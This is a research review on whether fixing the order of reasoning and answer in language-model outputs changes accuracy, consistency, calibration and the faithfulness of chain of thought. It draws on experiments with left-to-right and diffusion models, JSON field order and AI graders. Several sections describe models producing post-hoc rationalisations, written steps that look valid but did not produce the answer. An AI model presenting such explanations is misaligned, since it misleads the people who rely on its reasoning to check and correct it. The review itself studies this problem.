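# Does a fixed reasoning order make language models more reliable and faithful?

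## What a fixed reasoning order is and how its effects are measured

A fixed reasoning order is a procedure that a user or developer requires a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to follow when reaching and presenting an answer. It may be a single instruction, such as "think step by step before you answer", a template with headings for facts, assumptions and conclusion, or a form whose fields the model has to complete in a set order. People use these procedures to get better answers and to get explanations that let them check how the model reached those answers. A procedure can achieve one without the other, so researchers have to measure them separately.

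### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, set out the process mathematically. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens of thousands of them. A selection rule picks one token and adds it to the sequence. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these single predictions:

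p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The equation holds for any sequence, but it matters here because an ordinary language model generates text in this order, fixing each token before computing the next.

Influence between tokens therefore runs in one direction. During generation, later tokens do not exist yet. During training, the model processes complete texts, so designers block later tokens with a causal mask. The network computes a score for how strongly position i should draw on position j. In the formula given by *Attamba* (2024), the mask adds 0 to that score if j is at or before i, and minus infinity if j comes after i. The next operation turns scores into weights, and a score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero, so position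 40, for example, can draw only on positions 1 to 40.

Therefore, only sentences written before an answer can have helped to produce it, and the architecture does not guarantee that they did. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) explains that each written token gives the model another round of computation and leaves behind a stored result, which later rounds may or may not use.

Masked diffusion models are an exception to left-to-right writing. They start from a sequence of blanks and fill it in over many passes, keeping the most probable tokens and blanking the rest again. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Out of Order* that such a model can settle the end of a text before its beginning. Baptista and colleagues nevertheless describe left-to-right models as dominant today.

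### Chain of thought and thinking mode

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in words as it works toward an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate it with the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 cm. The model first writes that it needs the third side, then works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. When it adds the sides, the number 13 is already in the text, so the model can use it without deriving it again.

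Most recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write a separate reasoning trace before the visible reply. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use Claude, shows a request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace contains three divisions, with remainders 147, 21 and 0, and the visible reply then gives the answer, 21. The trace is made of ordinary tokens and comes first, so it can influence the reply but not the other way around.

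Thinking mode makes it harder for users to impose a reasoning order. Telling a model to give its answer first sets the order of the visible reply, but the hidden trace may already contain a full solution. Users cannot switch thinking off on several current models. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among these, and OpenAI no longer accepts the reasoning-effort setting "none" for its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol. The trace is also hard to check, because Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model and OpenAI does not show developers the reasoning tokens.

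### Three things a user can fix

A user might ask a model what six museum tickets cost if each ticket is 10 euros and groups of five or more get 20% off. The full price is 60 euros, the discount is 12, and the answer is 48. The user can specify where the answer appears in the reply, which steps the reply must name, or the syntax of the output.

| What the user fixes | What the model might write |
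|---|---|
| Position of the answer, reason-first | Six tickets cost 60 euros. The discount is 12 euros. Answer: 48 euros. |
| Position of the answer, answer-first | Answer: 48 euros. Six tickets cost 60 euros, and the discount is 12 euros. |
| Named steps | Facts: 10 euros each, six people, 20% off from five people up. Assumption: the discount covers all six tickets. Conclusion: 48 euros. |
| Syntax | {"steps": ["6 × 10 = 60", "60 − 12 = 48"], "final_answer": 48} |

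The two formats contain the same sentences but pose different computational problems. In the reason-first format, the model already has "60" and "12" in its context when it produces "48". In the answer-first format, with no thinking mode, it has to produce "48" from the question alone, using whatever the network can compute before that token. Yu and colleagues call this premature commitment and trace it to ordinary demands, such as the business-writing rule that conclusions come before arguments.

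A reasoning template is a prompt that names the steps, so it governs content as well as order. The assumption line in the table makes the model state a choice that the plain reason-first reply leaves unstated, and the line comes before the conclusion, where it could still affect the answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes professional versions, in which a model fills in a checklist, a grading rubric or a set of verification questions before it decides. These templates appeal to people who want control over the decision. For example, a doctor who corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist expects the final diagnosis to reflect the correction.

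Syntax can determine the reasoning order, though it looks like the most superficial of the three. An output schema lists the fields, types and order that the output must have. Developers usually write it for JSON, a text format that other programs can read, and providers can enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's guide to this feature, specifies that the fields come out in the order in which the schema lists them. Its algebra example puts "steps" above "final_answer". A developer who lists them the other way round imposes an answer-first format, perhaps without noticing. In a comparison of free text with JSON, a difference that looks like an effect of syntax may therefore come from the position of the answer.

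### Five outcomes

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It is the easiest outcome to measure, and many evaluations stop there.

Reliability means giving correct and usable answers consistently, across repeated runs, different wordings and different surrounding prompts. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone does not measure this. Two models can each score 50% on ten questions, one by getting the same five right on every run and the other by getting each of the ten right on half of its runs. A user can learn which questions to give the first model but can't predict when the second will be right. The paper's measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the questions, where p is the success rate on each question. The first model scores 1 and the second scores 0. A model that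 fails every time also scores 1, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording by dividing accuracy on rephrased prompts by accuracy on the originals and capping the result at 1.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. In the standard example, also used in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. A mediocre model can also be perfectly calibrated if, for example, it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Researchers often summarize the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a single number, the expected calibration error. Rabanser and colleagues treat calibration as one part of reliability, but it should be reported separately because a procedure might make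 a model's answers more consistent without making its stated confidence less inflated.

The remaining two outcomes concern the explanation. Plausibility is how convincing and readable an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which argues that human raters cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Raters need the explanation because they don't know how the model reached its answer, so they can only report whether it sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so there is always some input on which it doesn't match the model's computation, and every explanation would fail a yes-or-no test.

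Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into testable parts. Each step should be causally relevant. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step did not affect the answer. The conclusion should depend on the written reasoning, not on an unstated factor. The account should be complete, which means including every factor that mattered but not necessarily every operation inside the network. They also include soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets standards such as logical correctness, though they grant that a model can itself reason incorrectly. It seems better to leave soundness out of the definition, because a faithful account of a faulty calculation has to include the fault.

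An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, so answer-first formats automatically fail the requirement that the conclusion depend on the written reasoning. Such an explanation could still meet Jacovi and Goldberg's broader definition if it correctly reported the computation behind the answer. Nobody can observe that computation directly in human-readable form. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary with the task and the model.

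### How the outcomes come apart

The museum question illustrates the difference. Suppose an earlier message in the conversation contains the remark "last time we paid 48", and this remark determines the model's answer. The model writes "48 euros" and adds a calculation with 60 and 12 in it. The answer is correct and the calculation is mathematically valid, but the model did not get its answer from that calculation. If the ticket price rises to 11 euros, the written method gives 52.80, while a model that relies on the old remark may still write 48.

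Suppose the model writes "20% of 60 is 10", subtracts, and gets 50 euros, and that the mistaken line actually caused this result. The answer is wrong, but the explanation is faithful. In one respect this serves the user better than the correct answer did, because anyone who reads the calculation can find the mistake and change 10 to 12, which gives 48.

A third reply is valid JSON with every field filled in and a confidence of 0.99, but its final answer of 60 is wrong because the model left out the discount. OpenAI warns in its guide that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes". A schema for this question would not catch this one, because 60 and 48 are both valid numbers, and downstream software would accept the reply. One such error does not prove poor calibration, since a well-calibrated model that gives a hundred answers a confidence of 0.99 should get about one of them wrong.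 If ten were wrong, the stated confidence would be misleading.

### Two hypotheses about what a procedure changes

A model's output looks different when it follows an imposed procedure, and this has two possible explanations. The procedure may change the computation that determines the answer, with the written steps holding intermediate results that the model uses. Or the model would have reached the same answer anyway, and the template or schema changes only how the model accounts for it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for chain of thought in general, between reasoning as computation and reasoning as rationalisation. The second kind is often called post-hoc reasoning, because the answer was settled before the reasoning began.

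Somov and colleagues describe the difference in terms of the question (X), the written steps (M) and the answer (Y). If the model relies on the steps, X influences Y through M, and changing M should change Y. If it doesn't, X influences Y by a direct route inside the network, and M has no effect on Y. Both arrangements can produce exactly the same text, so steps that agree with the answer are poor evidence that the model relied on them. To test whether it did, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by editing a step and checking whether the answer changes with it.

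If moving the answer to the end of the reply raises accuracy by more than chance variation would, the answers have changed, so the procedure has changed the model's computation. The explanation may still be unfaithful, because the extra tokens may have helped by giving the network more rounds of computation while their wording misdescribed what those rounds did. Unchanged accuracy does not show that the procedure had no effect, since it could correct some answers and spoil an equal number of others.

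Both hypotheses can be partly true of a single reply. In the museum example, a model might compute 60 on the page and use it, while the line about assumptions has no effect on the result. The balance may also differ between questions. A model that can produce 48 at once doesn't need written steps, though it probably would for a twenty-step calculation. Li and colleagues caution that even if a test shows that the answer depends on the written reasoning, this does not establish that the model has put all of its relevant computation into words.

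## Reasoning before the answer or after it

Putting the reasoning above the answer helps when a model can work out a better answer on the page than it can produce at once. Let x be the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer. With no thinking mode, an answer-first model draws its answer from p(a | x), and a reason-first model draws it from p(a | x, r). The model could write many different traces, so the overall probability of an answer is a weighted sum over all of them:

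p(a | x, reason-first) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

A language model's probabilities need not all come from one consistent joint distribution. If they did, this sum would equal p(a | x) and the order would make no difference to accuracy. But the network computes its first answer token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and that pass does not sum over the traces the model could have written. For a long multiplication, the direct probabilities may favour a wrong number even though most traces would lead to the right one.

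Written steps can also introduce errors. Suppose a question takes four steps and the model gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, reason-first accuracy is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. That is more accurate than a direct answer that is right 25% of the time, and it would remain so for chains of up to 27 steps. But it is less accurate than a direct answer that is right 90% of the time. To match 90% over four steps, the model would need to get each step right about 97.4% of the time.

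The example's assumptions are crude, since models sometimes correct their own mistakes. But it roughly suggests that reason-first formats should do better on questions whose steps the model cannot do all at once, and may do worse on questions it can answer directly.

### Early comparisons

Wei and colleagues, who popularised chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, tested whether the order of reasoning and answer matters. Their prompts contained worked examples for the model to imitate. When the examples gave the reasoning after the answer, accuracy on grade-school word problems was about the same as with no reasoning at all. This counted against the idea that the examples help only by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to access, because both orders contained the same reasoning.

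The results were more mixed for questions about text. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) compared the two orders, "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain", in four models of the time. They used three tasks, each with 250 test questions. The first gave the model made-up statements such as "Danielle is a student" and asked who spends time with a student. The second, adversarial HotpotQA, required the model to combine facts from two paragraphs and ignore two misleading ones. The third, E-SNLI, asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

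| Model | Made-up statements, reason-first / answer-first | Adversarial HotpotQA, reason-first / answer-first | E-SNLI, reason-first / answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175B) | 29.6% / 40.2% | 52.6% / 43.3% | 39.3% / 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | 47.1% / 51.3% | 54.1% / 48.7% | 40.4% / 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | 58.5% / 53.6% | 58.2% / 51.5% | 41.8% / 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 86.9% / 81.1% | 82.4% / 77.2% | 75.6% / 69.4% |

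The reason-first format did better on HotpotQA with all four models. To answer a typical question there, such as how many chapters an author's most famous manga has, the model must identify the manga before it can look up the number. On E-SNLI the format did worse with three models and lowered InstructGPT's score by 17.6 points. Only text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four, improved with it on every task. Its gains were 5 to 6 points, and its E-SNLI score varied by more than that depending on which worked examples were used. Ye and Durrett could not explain why this model differed, because OpenAI had not published how it was made. They noted that the largest gains in earlier work came from tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding long integers.

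### Arithmetic in both orders

More recent experiments with arithmetic show how much an answer-first format can hurt performance. In January 2026, Yu and colleagues tested three models of similar size with the answer placed before the reasoning and after it. Qwen2.5-7B writes from left to right, LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion model trained from scratch, and Dream-7B is a diffusion model adapted from a left-to-right one. The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the harder Math500, and ReasonOrderQA, which they built for this purpose.

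ReasonOrderQA has 1,000 problems. In each one, the model must find several numbers hidden in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42", and put them into a formula. The formulas range in difficulty from X + Y + Z to (X − Y × Z) × W. In an answer-first format, the model has to find the numbers and calculate the result before it writes anything.

Qwen answered 91.8% of these problems correctly in the reason-first format and 29.4% in the answer-first format. LLaDA's accuracy fell much less, from 69.0% to 57.3%, and Dream's fell by about 16 points. On GSM8K the answer-first accuracies were roughly 23% for Qwen and 55% for LLaDA, and on Math500 they were roughly 15% and 20%. The paper also gives Qwen's largest loss as 67%, but it uses this figure both for the difference between two accuracies and for a relative drop, so the accuracies are more reliable.

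Qwen gets the most correct answers on ReasonOrderQA when it reasons first, so LLaDA's smaller loss does not make it the better choice in general. LLaDA, the diffusion model, has an advantage only when the answer must come before the reasoning.

### How diffusion models separate the two orders

LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, fills in blanks in order of confidence, not position. In these tests it had 256 blanks and filled in one token per pass, and each prediction could use the text on both sides. If the best candidate for an answer at the top has a probability of only 0.55, the model can first fill in higher-probability tokens further down, including the reasoning.

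Yu and colleagues tracked when LLaDA filled in its answer. The whole answer was in place by about pass 10 for the easiest formula, pass 63 for (X + Y) × Z, and pass 203 for the hardest formula. When they forced the same network to fix its tokens from left to right, the answer appeared between passes 10 and 13 at every level of difficulty, and answer-first accuracy fell from 57.3% to 47.2%. This is good evidence that waiting helped. Waiting probably does not account for the whole difference from Qwen, since 47.2% is still well above Qwen's 29.4%. Even when LLaDA fixes tokens from left to right, it computes predictions for the whole page on every pass.

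Even when LLaDA left the answers until late, it solved only 1 of the 109 hardest problems. With X + Y − Z, finding the numbers and combining them were about equally hard, so the model's confidence was not a reliable guide to which to do first, and accuracy levelled off early at about 55%. LLaDA also needed more passes on longer pages. With 64 blanks, it had identified nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 passes, but with 256 blanks this took between 20 and 87.

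### Diffusion models that answer too early

A diffusion model can also settle on an answer too soon when its reply puts the reasoning first. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (August 2026) recorded the pass at which each token became permanent. They asked for the answer at the end of the reply, then checked whether the model had fixed the answer before fixing half of the reasoning above it. On 1,069 GSM8K questions, LLaDA-8B did this in 15.9% of its replies. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%.

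The researchers then let the model fix tokens only within 16 positions of the leftmost blank, which kept it from jumping ahead to the answer. Accuracy rose to 82.5% without the extra instruction and 83.2% with it. On the competition problems of MATH-500, with 512 blanks, LLaDA settled the answer early in 73.9% of its replies, and the restriction added 8.1 points. With 1,024 blanks, the model wrote little after settling the answer, and the gain shrank to 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

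These findings make the result from Yu and colleagues harder to interpret. Similar accuracy in both orders could mean that a diffusion model reasons before it answers, wherever the answer appears in the output. It could also mean that the model settles the answer early in both cases, so the requested order hardly matters. The timing data from ReasonOrderQA suggest that the model reasons first on some arithmetic problems, but Yeom and colleagues show that LLaDA often settles the answer early.

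Comparing early answers with late ones cannot establish that the timing caused the errors, because early answers may occur on different questions. Yeom and colleagues therefore delayed the answer themselves. They turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems with four options, taking the wrong options from other questions with answers of a similar size. The page had 280 blanks for reasoning, followed by one for the answer letter. The researchers kept that last blank empty until pass 140, about halfway through.

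Holding back any token might change the result, so the researchers added a matched control. For each question, they first let the model run freely and recorded when it fixed each token. They then ran it again, holding back one reasoning token that the model had originally fixed at almost the same time as the answer, usually within one pass. This token stayed blank until pass 140, just as the answer had when it was held back.

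| Model | No delay | Delayed reasoning token | Delayed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer beat the control by 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points, which shows that not every equally long delay works as well. Delaying other influential tokens might have had a similar effect, so the comparison does not show that the answer blank is special because it holds the conclusion. Dream fixed the answer almost immediately when the layout reserved a blank for it, but usually did so about 42% of the way through on MATH-500, which had no reserved blank. The gain may therefore not be the same size in ordinary replies.

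Delaying the verdict had the opposite effect in a fact-checking experiment. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave LLaDA-8B 500 claims with evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification. The model reached its verdict within the first few passes in either order, and accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict first and 89.0% with the justification first. Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had filled in part of the justification. Waiting for a quarter of the justification made no real difference, but accuracy fell to 79.2% when the model had to wait for half and 71.9% when it had to wait for nine tenths. The model often had the right verdict early but dropped it as mistakes accumulated in the justification.

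LLaDA started from about 86% accuracy in both experiments, yet waiting until halfway helped with arithmetic and hurt with fact-checking. The quality of the direct answer therefore cannot predict the effect by itself. In the four-step example, the effect also depends on how reliable the steps are, and Devasier's justifications, limited to about 48 tokens, were apparently not reliable enough.

Devasier also tested two left-to-right models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, scored 89.5% with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first. A small difference is unsurprising for Qwen3, which had already reasoned before its visible reply. These were single runs, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence either way.

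### Field order in JSON

Swapping two fields in a JSON schema can change a model's accuracy. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, asked GPT-4o reasoning questions from the LiveBench test set, such as how many pieces result from cutting a triangle along two parallel lines. The model answered using two schemas that differed only in whether the reasoning field or the answer field came first. Accuracy over three runs was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first.

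The test was small. Castillo does not state how many questions there were, but the percentages are consistent with 50 questions, which would mean 70 correct replies out of 150 against 50 out of 150. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, from 35% to 58% and from 23% to 45%. But Castillo tested both formats on the same questions, so a paired comparison is more informative. Castillo's one-sided paired test gave a p-value below 0.01. An effect seems likely for this model and these puzzles, but its size is uncertain.

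In Aleksiev's *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, the order hardly mattered when four GPT models named the style of a painting, a task that depends mostly on recognition. GPT-4.1 scored 52.3% with the answer first and 50.4% with the reasoning first, and the other three models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points. In a harder version, the models had to turn the style into a number, add two and pick a string of that length from a list. All the scores on this version were very low. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when the reasoning came first, while the other models' scores changed by less than two points. Aleksiev gives neither the number of images nor any error bars, so the one large change could be due to chance.

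Some software has reversed the order without the developer's knowledge. Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell by more than ten points when the schema was supplied through Google's Python toolkit. The paper traces the drop to alphabetical sorting. The schema listed "reasoning" and then "answer", but the toolkit put "answer" first. Castillo tested 100 randomly generated schemas, and the output was in alphabetical order every time. When he renamed the answer field "solution", which comes after "reasoning" in the alphabet, the drop disappeared, and Gemini scored 93.0% on GSM8K, against 93.7% in free text.

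Other developers reported the same sorting in *Gemini does not respect the order of the properties in a schema*, a thread on Google's developer forum, and one of them found the same workaround. Castillo later added that a newer version of the toolkit seemed to have fixed the problem. Developers can check any system for this reordering by looking at the raw output, since a program that reads fields by name does not show the order in which the model wrote them.

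### Questions about images

Larger tests with images show that answering first can be clearly better. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, gave models a photograph of everyday life in the Arab world and three plausible statements, only one of them true of the picture. On 500 items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors on 9.2% when it reasoned first and 5.0% when it answered first. A 3B version's error rate fell from 14.2% to 8.2%, so it did better answering first than the 7B model did reasoning first.

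Switching the larger model to answer-first changed 39 of its 500 choices. It corrected 29 errors, introduced 8 and replaced one wrong choice with another in 2 cases. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this imbalance. Hoque and Hossain suspect that when a model writes fluently about a false but plausible statement, its own text makes the statement more convincing, but they did not test this directly. They checked a more mundane explanation in another model, InternVL2, which sometimes ran out of space before it reached an answer. This happened in 3.2% of its reason-first replies, but excluding them lowered the error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%.

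A second study found large effects in both directions. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of answer and explanation in JSON replies from two models with about 7 billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a sentence agreed with a picture, contradicted it or did neither. For contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2% when it reasoned first and 52.1% when it answered first. LLaVA-1.5 did better answering first, scoring 75.6% compared with 62.4% when it reasoned first. The result for contradictions is based on 5,720 examples, so it is far more reliable than those of the small JSON tests.

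In another task, Qwen had to choose which of two images matched a caption. Changing the order seems mainly to have shifted which image the model favoured, rather than how well it reasoned. When the first image was correct, it scored 71.5% reasoning first and 42.5% answering first. When the second was correct, it scored 55.5% reasoning first and 82.5% answering first. The averages are almost equal, at 63.5% and 62.5%. Reason-first replies were also more often in a format that the scoring program could not read, which added noise to the results.

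Liang and colleagues reduced the models' sensitivity to order by training them on explanations in both orders, using 100,000 examples for the task with sentences and pictures. Qwen's scores for contradictions rose to 87.4% when it reasoned first and 88.4% when it answered first. Before training, it had scored 27 points higher when it reasoned first.

The order can affect individual answers even when accuracy barely changes. Before training, Qwen scored 86.2% when it reasoned first and 87.8% when it answered first on the easier questions in a test of everyday knowledge about photographs, but the two formats gave different answers to 8.5% of the questions. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes using such disagreements to test reliability. A developer asks each question in both orders, and a mismatch shows at least one answer is wrong, provided the question has only one right answer.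 Agreement is less informative, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice.

### AI graders

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' output or students' work, and many ask it to explain its score. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared ChatGPT's ratings of summaries and conversations with ratings by people. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.34 when ChatGPT was told to give only a score, 0.56 when it scored first and then explained, and 0.64 when it analysed the summary first. For relevance, the correlation was higher when it scored first (0.51) than when it analysed first (0.44). Overall, neither order was significantly better.

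It is surprising that asking for an explanation after the score helps, since the score has already been written. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its ratings gives ratings that are easier to justify. The prompt that demanded only a score may also have been poor. When they replaced it with an ordinary question about how coherent the summary was, the correlation rose to 0.46, although most replies still contained only a number. Comparing reasoning first with no reasoning therefore mixes the effect of order with the effect of asking for an explanation. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment has to ask for an explanation in both conditions.

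In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) compared the two orders by having four GPT models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). An older version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when its reasons came first and 3.26 when the score came first. A newer version averaged 7.54 and 7.69, respectively. The order can therefore shift a grader's scores by about two points on a ten-point scale, but the study had no human ratings, so it does not show which scores were more accurate. The differences also shrank when the researchers removed some special scoring rules from the prompt.

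Findings on essay scoring conflict. In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (2024), models that received only a prompt scored essays better when they wrote feedback first. In *FeedEval* (2026), models trained to write feedback first scored essays less well than models trained to give the score first. Training may explain the difference, because a model that has learned from many scored essays could recognise the right score without writing anything first. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in other ways.

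Explaining first may also make a grader more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested graders that were told to give a verdict with no explanation. Their consistency generally fell on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less stable, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. The test removed the explanation instead of moving it after the verdict, so it cannot separate the benefit of explaining first from the benefit of being asked to explain at all.

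A test with a more recent model has a similar limitation. In *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality*, Tseng, Akgun and Liu (2026) had GPT-5.1 rate questions for a statistics course. Giving a rationale before the rating raised its agreement with human ratings of cognitive depth from 70.5% to 87.0%, and of openness, meaning how freely students could answer, from 55.7% to 63.0%. But the rationale prompt also required extra analysis, such as listing the different answers a student might give, so the gain may have come from those steps rather than from the order. Clearer definitions of the score levels, without a rationale, raised agreement further, to 95.0% for depth and 83.3% for openness, although the model was rating a different set of questions.

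## How much a reasoning instruction adds when the model already reasons

The gain from a reasoning instruction is the model's accuracy with the instruction minus its accuracy when it answers directly. The direct-answer baseline is hard to measure because the model may reason in writing even when it is supposed to give only the answer. For example, a model asked for only the price of the six museum tickets may write "60 − 12" before it writes 48. The model then reasons in both conditions, so the instruction appears to add nothing, even if the model could not have found the price without writing out the calculation.

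### Models that keep reasoning

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models still reason before answering when their thinking mode is off or at its minimum. Five models had it switched off, and a sixth was set to its minimum level. GPT-5.5 judged whether the text before each answer contained a reasoning step, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count. Five people labelled 402 of these texts and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average.

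| Type of question | Replies with visible reasoning, thinking off | The same, plus "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The form of a question affected how often Qwen3-32B reasoned visibly, even when the content stayed the same. The researchers took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and gave them to the model in three forms. It reasoned visibly in 37% of replies when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it chose from options, and 90% when it had to produce the number.

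On the open-ended questions, the strict instruction raised the share of answers without visible reasoning from almost none to about 40%, and mean accuracy fell by about 15 points. So the visible reasoning probably helped, at least on mathematics.

Despite its name, the common baseline "NoThinking" does not measure a model's accuracy without reasoning. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes the method as filling the model's thinking block with a sentence declaring the thinking finished, but the prompt still tells the model to reason step by step. The paper itself presents the method as a way to draw out a short chain of thought.

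### Requested and forced answers

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters. They reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing prevented the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition. Their own experiment put each question to each model in three ways:

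- With chain of thought, the prompt added "Let's think step by step."
- In the requested baseline, the prompt asked for the final answer only, without any working.
- In the forced baseline, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer box into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The main panel had 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, all with thinking mode off. They answered mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 and logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The BIG-Bench Hard results cover 28 of the models. The researchers held back a fourth test, HotpotQA, until they had finished their other analyses. Because small changes in wording can shift accuracy, they sampled 24 prompt templates for each test and averaged the results.

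A requested answer counts as long if it runs past 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. The share of long answers, w, averaged 43% across models on each of the two mathematics tests and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A judge model read 2,525 of the requested answers and found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Short answers almost never contained a step, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

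The long answers were also more accurate than forced ones. On MATH-500 questions where the requested answers were long, models got 38.0% right, compared with 17.7% with forced answers and 46.9% with chain of thought. Where the requested answers were short, models got 24.3% right, slightly less than the 27.9% they got with forced answers.

The questions on which models write more might also differ in other ways, so Ariel and colleagues also varied the wording of the request for an answer. Some wordings led a model to write at length more often than others did. Accuracy rose with w, while forced accuracy stayed flat, in all 13 models whose w moved by at least 0.2 on GSM8K and all 15 whose w moved that much on MATH-500. This is stronger evidence that the reasoning itself raised the baseline, because the questions and the models stayed the same.

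The largest contrast came from Qwen4-Max, a commercial model the researchers ran with its thinking mode off. It was the most accurate of the 36 models tested on both mathematics sets. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain of thought added 2.7 points to its requested accuracy (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9) and 16.0 points to its forced accuracy (12.5 to 19.5). When asked for the answer alone, the model had still given long answers to 79% of the questions.

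### Correcting the baseline

A simple formula connects the two gains. Let C be accuracy with chain of thought, F forced accuracy and R requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain of thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then a mixture of the two:

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting both sides from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

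C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, w is 0.79, so the formula predicts a requested gain of 21% of the forced gain of 16.0 points. This is 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

The formula also shows that changing the baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gains 40 points over its forced answers but reasons in 80% of its requested answers, while model B gains 20 points over its forced answers and never reasons unasked. Model A gains more against the forced baseline, but against the requested baseline it gains only 8 points, while model B still gains 20.

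Ariel and colleagues looked for such reversals in every pair of models. In the table, a correct answer counts even if the model put it in the wrong format.

| Test | Pairs of models | Order differs between the baselines | Order still differs after multiplying by 1 − w |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 406 | 87 | 53 |
| MATH-500 | 406 | 80 | 25 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 378 | 85 | 47 |
| HotpotQA | 406 | 84 | 88 |

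On each test, about one pair in five changed order between the two baselines. Many of these pairs had clearly different gains. With stricter scoring of the answer format, 314 pairs on MATH-500 had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of them reversed. Switching between two prompt templates under the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs on the first three tests.

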